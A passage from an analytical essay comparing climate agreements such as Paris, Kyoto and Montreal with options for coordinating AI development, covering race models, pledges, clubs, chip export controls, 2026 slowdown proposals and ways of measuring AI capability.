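Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 follow-up varied that uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to every player, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 80% of groups succeeded. When they knew only that the number was between 145 and 155, 40% did. When the range was 140 to 160 or wider, every group failed.

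The sudden drop occurs because a selfish player buys an expensive chip only if it is worth more to them than the €1 it costs. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 20 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points. That is worth €0.75 to the buyer, or €0.80 with the €0.05 payment, so a selfish player doesn't buy it. If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip is worth about €1.55 to the buyer, which is enough to make buying it worthwhile. In both cases, the chip is worth far more than €1 to the ten players together.

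Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether better information could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold. They ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, in which the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. In round six, some groups learned that the range had narrowed. A warning that placed the threshold between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A warning that placed it between $84 and $156 did not have this effect. According to the paper's review of earlier experiments, players facing an uncertain threshold also pledge less than they say the group needs and then contribute less than they pledged.

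For AI, experts do not agree on a range for the point at which a system could escape human control. This is worse than the uncertainty in most of these experiments, where players knew the odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse still when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant difference. The effect of slowing down is also uncertain. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of AI safety research provides. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company has to make its final model 57 times less dangerous to meet a monthly risk limit, and has 30 months to do it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

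Cooperation on AI could still succeed despite the results of these experiments, because the size of the loss also matters. In the 2014 game, a loss of more than €95 instead of €15 would have made the expensive chips worth buying even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. People who fear extinction think the loss from AI is at least that large compared with the sacrifices caution requires. Uncertainty about the threshold is a much bigger obstacle among people who expect only moderate damage.

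### Racing between two developers

A country that free rides on climate mitigation leaves the emissions cuts to others. It may gain some business from cheap energy, but it gets no special reward for emitting the most. AI developers have an additional motive to avoid restraint, because the first to build a much better system may take most of the market. A developer that slows down may lose that market to a rival.

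A two-developer example separates these motives. Each developer chooses to go fast or slow. The faster one wins a prize worth 100, and if they go at the same speed, each has an equal chance of winning it. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if both go fast, 10% if one does and 2% if neither does. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer loses L.

| Own speed | Rival's speed | Average payoff | If L = 200 | If L = 1,000 |
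|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 40 − 0.2L | 0 | −160 |
| Slow | Fast | −0.1L | −20 | −100 |
| Fast | Slow | 90 − 0.1L | 70 | −10 |
| Slow | Slow | 49 − 0.02L | 45 | 29 |

At L = 200, a developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does, by 20 if the rival is fast and by 25 if the rival is slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 0, although each would get 45 if both went slow. At L = 1,000, going slow is always better, so neither developer needs a treaty to slow down. When L is between 400 and about 512, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

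Beliefs about the danger can therefore change a developer's best choice even if nobody else changes theirs. This is seldom true of a single emitter. If everyone in the ten-country model learns that warming is twice as harmful as they thought, the cost of a cut falls from 4.5 to 2.25 times its benefit to each country, so a country acting alone still loses by cutting. The stable treaty even shrinks from five members to three, although it does more good in total because each cut is worth more. A country with a small share of world emissions hardly affects its own climate, whatever it believes, whereas each developer in the example changes its own chance of disaster by 8 or 10 percentage points.

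However, a loss of 1,000 is ten times the prize, and a company cannot lose much more money than it has. L reaches that level only if the people in charge also count the loss of their own lives or other people's. The example leaves out harm to everyone else, so a speed that suits both developers may still be too fast for the public.

The result also depends on whether a second fast developer adds to the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that it does not, because the first superintelligent system settles the outcome, so restraint achieves nothing once a rival is building. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is low, but at a higher chance it becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the shift happens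 at a 10% chance of doom. In a stag hunt, an agreement would need no penalties, but each side would need verification to be sure that the other had stopped.

The same change appears in the two-developer example if the risk is 20% whenever anyone goes fast. At L = 1,000 a developer facing a slow rival still prefers to go slow, but one facing a fast rival now prefers to go fast. Fear of catastrophe is then enough to sustain an agreement but may not be enough to start one.

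Dasdan (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Dasdan's index of coordination difficulty ranks AI governance above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. But Dasdan calls the index heuristic, and it rests on judgements about how strongly each condition for failure applies. One condition is that a party gains more by defecting than by cooperating, and whether that holds for AI depends on the loss a developer fears.

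### What the published race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of the AI race. In the model, each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The value of arriving first can lead teams to take too much risk, and adding teams can make this worse. So can telling teams how capable their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to give up more safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether human players respond most to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their place in the race. It reached a similar conclusion, that falling behind drives unsafe choices.

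*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this kind of model to study the number of competing firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. The same happens in the two-developer example at L = 300, where both developers lose 20 on average by going fast, but one that slowed down alone would lose 30. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate". This could help explain why some company leaders continue to build AI while warning about it and asking for regulation.

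Firms in these models choose once and cannot react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other over time, which makes restraint possible because each can respond to what the other does. Safety research improves at a steady rate as the firms advance, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, and racing is no longer an equilibrium (a set of choices where neither firm would gain by changing only its own). In the middle range, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but a race is still possible even when safety research nearly keeps up with the fastest development. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead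 before its rival responds.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with remarks from January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the paper's model, stopping is permanent, and when risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. The firms stop in time to avoid the worst outcome if they see each other's decisions immediately, but they may never stop if they learn of those decisions slowly.

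Trust also matters, because a firm may fear that its rival is reckless and will never stop. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster. With a moderate amount, they may either stop at once or never stop. In that case, better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better, since each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This is more consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information than it first appears, because knowing that a rival is close encourages a firm to hurry, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop too.

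Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the race is free riding and how much is competition for the prize. The model follows companies from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which for small risks is roughly the probability of catastrophe. A rule that binds all N companies should slow them down as long as V is at least r, the monthly cost of waiting. A company racing on its own accepts the delay only if

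$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning. Gan uses three companies, r = 0.25% a month, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. Under the common rule, a month's delay is justified if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, while a racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Free riding accounts for only 0.5 points of the gap, because each company counts a third of the danger it creates, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

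With these numbers, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule. If the prize did not depend on speed, free riding alone would leave the risk at 12%. If companies counted all the danger they created but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. The two motives reinforce each other, so the share of the added risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which motive is removed first. The average over the two orders is 65%.

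These figures are illustrations. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the model's companies would race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), some firms may instead delay releasing AI to learn from their rivals' experiments, a form of free riding that slows things down.

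The models differ on whether one company can get its rivals to slow down by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if they believe the company's commitment. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they could lose, but speed up if it is small. Even when rivals slow down, the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule for everyone would provide. At L = 200 in the two-developer example, the rival goes fast whether or not the other developer slows down.

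Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, raising the share of compute that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the companies did not race faster in response.

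## Pledges, clubs and trade penalties

An agreement that sets no limit on speed, like the White House accord, is easy to join because it requires little of its members. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a general trade-off between breadth and depth, in which stricter rules attract fewer countries. Three designs from environmental policy handle this trade-off differently.

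Under *pledge and review*, each party sets its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing it. Members of a *club* accept a common obligation and impose a penalty, such as a tariff, on non-members. A *treaty with trade restrictions* is open to every country and forbids its members to trade the regulated product with non-members. Non-members can still trade with a club if they pay the tariff, but a treaty with trade restrictions shuts them out of its members' market for that product.

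### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is the main example of pledge and review. Every five years, each country submits a plan with an emissions target that should go further than its last one. Countries report on their progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Governments carry out a global stocktake every five years, starting in 2023, to see how far the world is from the agreement's temperature goal before they write their next plans. Countries are legally required to submit the plans and reports, but not to meet the targets. A committee follows up on missing plans, but the agreement requires it to be "non-punitive".

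Negotiators chose this structure partly because of the US Senate. According to Cihon and colleagues, they expected the Senate to reject a treaty with binding targets, so they wrote one that a president could join without Senate approval.

The agreement has no penalties, so it relies on embarrassment and reassurance. A government that falls behind must show it publicly, and one that sees others cutting emissions has less reason to fear paying alone. Neither pressure is strong. Only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for submitting their 2035 plans. By October 2026 about two-thirds of countries had submitted new plans, according to the UNEP text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If countries carry out these plans in full, emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below their 2025 level. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary breach would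 require a 45% reduction over the same period.

Projected warming has nevertheless fallen. In 2014 the IPCC projected 3.7 to 4.8°C by 2100 if countries made no further effort to cut emissions. In November 2015, weeks before the Paris conference, UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C if countries kept their first pledges. It now projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their present pledges. The projection based on pledges has therefore fallen by 0.4 to 0.9°C, though UNEP's methods have changed since 2015.

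People disagree about how much of this Paris caused. Supporters can point out that the agreement made nearly every government write a climate plan, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and a government can easily pledge cuts that cheap solar panels would have brought anyway. In 2024 Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply. This is good evidence that some national policies work, but it doesn't show that governments adopted them because of Paris. Economists could compare countries that had Kyoto targets with countries that didn't, but they can't make a similar comparison for Paris because almost every country joined.

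President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined under President Biden within months. No other country followed it out. Like the Kyoto Protocol, the agreement survived the loss of a large member but gave that member no reason to stay.

The second withdrawal may last longer, because the United States is also leaving the 1992 convention. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so from February 2027 a president who wants to return will have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

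### The Seoul commitments

The companies that made promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 also used pledge and review. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. Their safety frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, and had to define the level of risk each company would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model. Each company chose its own level, as each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement.

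Companies only partly kept their Seoul promises. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and delivered it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking its promises. Google said it was honouring them.

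Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents are deadly. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure what the companies wrote down, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. The researchers also found that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices in its rivals' frameworks.

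The commitments also did nothing to keep a company that honored them from falling behind its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. A country can make the same argument for weakening its Paris target, but a company racing for a prize feels the pressure sooner.

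The pledges were still useful as a draft for legislation. California's SB 53 requires frameworks much like those the Seoul companies promised voluntarily, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Cooperation between governments on AI remains mostly voluntary, as Natorski found in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and only a few states actively participate in the most important efforts.

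### Climate clubs and the EU's border levy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the climate club in 2015 as a way to prevent free riding. Each member would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made serious emissions cuts survived. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside, because joining would have cost them more than the tariff did.

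In the ten-country treaty example, a cut costs a country 4.5 and is worth 1 to each of the ten, so a country that joins an existing treaty loses 3.5. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5. Five members can impose a cost of only 2.5, less than the 3.5 lost by joining, so the outsiders stay out. Eight members can impose a cost of 4, so the ninth country joins and then the tenth. With the same tariff, the club can therefore be stable at five members or ten, depending on how many countries start it. The example leaves out the tariffs' cost to members and any retaliation.

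The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the first large test of a similar idea. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have to pay for the emissions released in making them. The price follows the EU's carbon market, with a deduction for any carbon price paid in the country of origin. After a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, the charge applies to goods imported from 1 January 2026. Importers will start buying certificates to pay it in February 2027. The charge is small at first because the EU is phasing it in until 2034, while it withdraws the free permits it gives its own factories.

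Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the EU levy falls on the carbon in particular goods, so a country with no climate policy pays nothing on most of its exports. Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods because charges on carbon content would be too small to persuade many countries to join. The levy is mainly meant to stop factories from moving to places where pollution is free.

The EU's carbon levy on imports gives other governments a reason to price carbon, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey and India have been setting up carbon markets, and the levy is probably part of the reason, although both had other motives. India, China and Russia have called the levy protectionist, and Russia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2025. The risk of breaking WTO rules has long influenced environmental policy. Cihon and colleagues describe a "chilling"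 effect, in which negotiators leave trade measures out of environmental treaties to avoid that risk. Governments have also set up a Climate Club, which began with the G7, but it lacks the charge on outsiders that made Nordhaus's club work.

### Controls on advanced chips

The closest equivalent in AI to a club tariff is control over advanced chips, because most frontier developers depend on chips that American companies design. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

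In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that was more like a club. It gave close allies almost unrestricted access to chips and set limits for most other countries, but a data-centre operator could exceed the limits by meeting American security standards. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

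Current export controls exclude rivals without rewarding restraint. An Indian steelmaker can reduce what its customers owe under the EU levy by producing cleaner steel. A Chinese AI company can't similarly gain access to the best American chips by training more slowly or letting inspectors in. The H200 decision made access conditional on payment rather than restraint. Security standards like those in the Biden rule could reward companies for guarding chips and model weights carefully, but not for training more slowly.

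The controls could still encourage caution indirectly, if American companies used their lead to spend longer on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to keep the controls partly for this reason. Critics answer that the controls encourage China to build its own chips, and that once it has enough, threatening to withhold American ones will have little effect. In June Amodei proposed a coalition that comes closer to a real club. Democracies would coordinate on access to chips, export controls and safety standards, according to saanyaojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. The coalition would reward restraint if members had to meet the safety standards to get the chips, and if countries outside could join on the same terms.

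### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol mainly limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. It initially required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every UN member has now joined. Together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers, and according to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by around 2040.

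Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from non-members or, after a few years, sell CFCs to them. The ban also covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members lost more of their market, which gave exporters like South Korea a good reason to join. The protocol exempted any non-member that could show it was meeting the limits. Unlike American chip controls, the ban therefore rewarded restraint even by a government that refused to sign.

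The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Production was also concentrated, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The company endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before the protocol.

Some substitutes did not yet exist when governments signed. DuPont had shelved its research on alternatives in the early 1980s and resumed it when regulation looked likely. Cihon and colleagues note that the protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and that governments took almost three decades to agree to limit them.

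Countries also had strong reasons to act alone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country acted. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were close to what they would have chosen without a treaty. If so, the trade ban deserves less credit for the early cuts, though it may still have brought in reluctant countries later.

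Schwab's proposal to copy parts of the Montreal Protocol assumes that AI has enough in common with CFCs. The table compares AI with the fossil fuels that Kyoto tried to limit.

| What helped in Montreal | Fossil fuels under Kyoto | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes that companies could develop within years | Clean energy was mostly more expensive | Nobody has a safer system that is clearly as useful |
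| Few producers | Many thousands of producers and billions of users | A handful of developers, and even fewer makers of advanced chips |
| Aid to poorer countries | Some money for clean projects, but no limits in return | Few poorer countries can build frontier AI, but many want to use it |
| A ban on trade with outsiders | None | Practical for chips, much harder for software |
| A large gain from acting alone | Small for most countries | Large only for a country that fears catastrophe |

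AI has few producers, which makes it more like CFCs than fossil fuels. A treaty could start with the United States, China and the few places that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them. Unlike cutting fossil fuel use, it would not require changing how billions of people heat their homes. A ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty would also be practical, at least until they can make their own. A ban on AI services would be harder to enforce because people can download a model without it passing through customs, where officers can inspect goods such as refrigerators.

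The main reason to doubt the comparison is that frontier AI has no ready substitute. A government that banned CFCs could expect its citizens to keep their refrigerators, but one that limits frontier AI has to ask people to wait for better medicines and software, and its armed forces to do without abilities that a rival may have. DuPont's example shows that a treaty can help create a substitute, but chemists already had a good idea of which compounds to try. AI researchers have promising safety methods, but they are less confident than the chemists were that any of them will work, in this case by making a much more capable system safe.

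In an AI treaty, aid to poorer countries is likely to matter less for stopping them from building frontier AI than for giving them access to it. India could have built enough CFC factories to undermine the Montreal Protocol, but few poorer countries could afford a frontier AI company. They might still refuse to enforce a trade ban that kept them from using AI, so a treaty could offer them cheap access to approved models in return for enforcing it.

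As in the two-developer race, whether a country would gain by limiting AI alone depends on how much it fears catastrophe and on what its rival does. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better guide than Kyoto to how an AI treaty could be enforced, but it gives much less reason to expect governments to want one.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned that capabilities might grow too fast for people to understand or control the systems, and that strong pressure kept companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" this work. The signatories included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki,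 chief scientist of OpenAI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their proposal comes at an earlier stage than pledges, clubs or trade penalties.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face incident. The essay set out three steps:

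1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. This commitment is a form of pledge and review, but the review is much closer than under the Paris Agreement because the reviewers work inside the company. Limits shared by companies in democracies would resemble a club, although Amodei warns that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. The global step has no penalty of its own, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip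 controls while it negotiates.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a national law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that one suggestion was a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. They report that Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, and that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

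A national law can stop free riding only among companies in one country, so it would need an international counterpart. OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each limit. Like a club, this would impose a common obligation, but companies would have to agree on how to measure ability. The proposal also has no obvious penalty for a company that stays out.

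The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

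These talks involve less commitment than pledge and review, since neither country has set a target. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But a working channel could make a stronger agreement easier to reach later, because each side would learn how the other behaves when something goes wrong.

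### The case against them

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up or a business with many small custom models cannot. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also says companies worried about speed can slow down by themselves, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI.

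The point about fixed costs is a good one, though lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California largely did in SB 53. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those anyone can download and alter, so an exemption wide enough to protect start-ups might also exempt some dangerous systems. Cihon and colleagues add that a central regulator can be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one institution to influence, though large companies can also afford to lobby many.

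Anthropic's potential profit matters less. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and its support for the Montreal Protocol helped both its business and the ozone layer. A better test is whether a rule would reduce the danger even if a different company had proposed it. Sacks's alternatives are weak against the largest risks. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and a court can't make a company pay the full cost of a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

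Other critics focus on China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a slowdown would help America's main rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei largely asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. If Bauschard is right, the United States could safely slow down more than Amodei suggests.

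Chinese critics object that China is being asked to cooperate and threatened with containment at the same time. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts that China's help will eventually be needed, while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

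China has its own interest in getting the chips, but the objection points to a real weakness in the plan. The controls give China no reason to slow down if they would stay the same either way. The United States could offer chips in return for verified limits, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with non-members that met its terms. But the United States would then have to give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

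## Measuring the danger and agreeing on the science

A bargain trading chips for verified limits would need a quantity to limit, a way for each government to check the other's figures, and enough agreement about the danger for both sides to think the limit worth having. Measurement, verification and scientific agreement are separate problems, and climate policy dealt with them at different times and by different means. The IPCC takes no measurements of its own and inspects nobody, though people who call for an "IPCC for AI" sometimes expect one institution to handle all three problems.

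### The tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent

Climate policy has a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and taxes and tradable permits depend on having one. Each greenhouse gas is converted into the amount of CO2 that would trap as much heat over a chosen period, usually 100 years. A tonne of methane from a gas well counts as about 30 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years and about 80 over 20 years, because methane traps a lot of heat and then breaks down within a decade or so. The choice of period is a convention, but the conversion rates for a given period come from physics. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming.

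Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2026 that measurement of this kind often makes regulation possible. Charles David Keeling began recording CO2 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and his graph, the Keeling curve, showed governments that the gas was building up. American fuel economy standards relied on test rigs with rollers, which let regulators measure every car's fuel use under the same conditions. More recently, satellites with infrared instruments have traced methane leaks to particular operators. Steinhardt writes that companies now repair major leaks within days of detection, and that the European Union has set monitoring standards for imported fuel as a result.

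These cases show that regulators needed the measurements, but that measurements weren't enough. Governments signed the climate convention 34 years after Keeling started measuring CO2, which has risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to almost 428. Congress passed the fuel economy law in 1975, after an oil embargo gave it a reason to. Steinhardt's account of the methane satellites is also too optimistic, since UNEP reported in 2025 that governments and companies had responded to only about 12% of its satellite alerts. Test rigs can also fail if the product detects the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect a test and cut pollution only while it was running.

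Steinhardt wants public data on how fast AI capabilities are growing and standard tests for faults such as flattery and deception. Companies might then compete on the results, as carmakers do on fuel economy. Standard tests would also help regulators enforce laws like SB 53, because different developers' results are currently hard to compare.

### Compute, task length and incidents

Training compute is AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of CO2, and the EU bases its threshold of 10^25 operations on it. It is easy to estimate because training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

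Compute is an unstable measure of capability because better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could therefore match it with about 8 × 10^23, far below the threshold. A tonne of CO2, by contrast, causes about as much warming now as it did in 1990.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability more directly with the *time horizon*. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is a measure of the task's difficulty, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. By May 2026 the best models had become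 too capable for the test, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published a longer test in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

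The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

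Time horizons also measure ability, which is only part of the danger. A model with a week-long horizon may do little harm if it has good safeguards, while a less capable one could give someone dangerous advice about a virus.

One could count the harm itself instead. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which recorded AI incidents rise from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. But the OECD finds incidents through news reports, so the count also rises when journalists pay more attention to AI. Counting past incidents also gives little warning of a catastrophe that has never happened.

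### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another unit. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its *perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss.

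In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly relies on intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so perplexity could help companies compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki also released OpenAI's figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. In METR's analysis of these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February.

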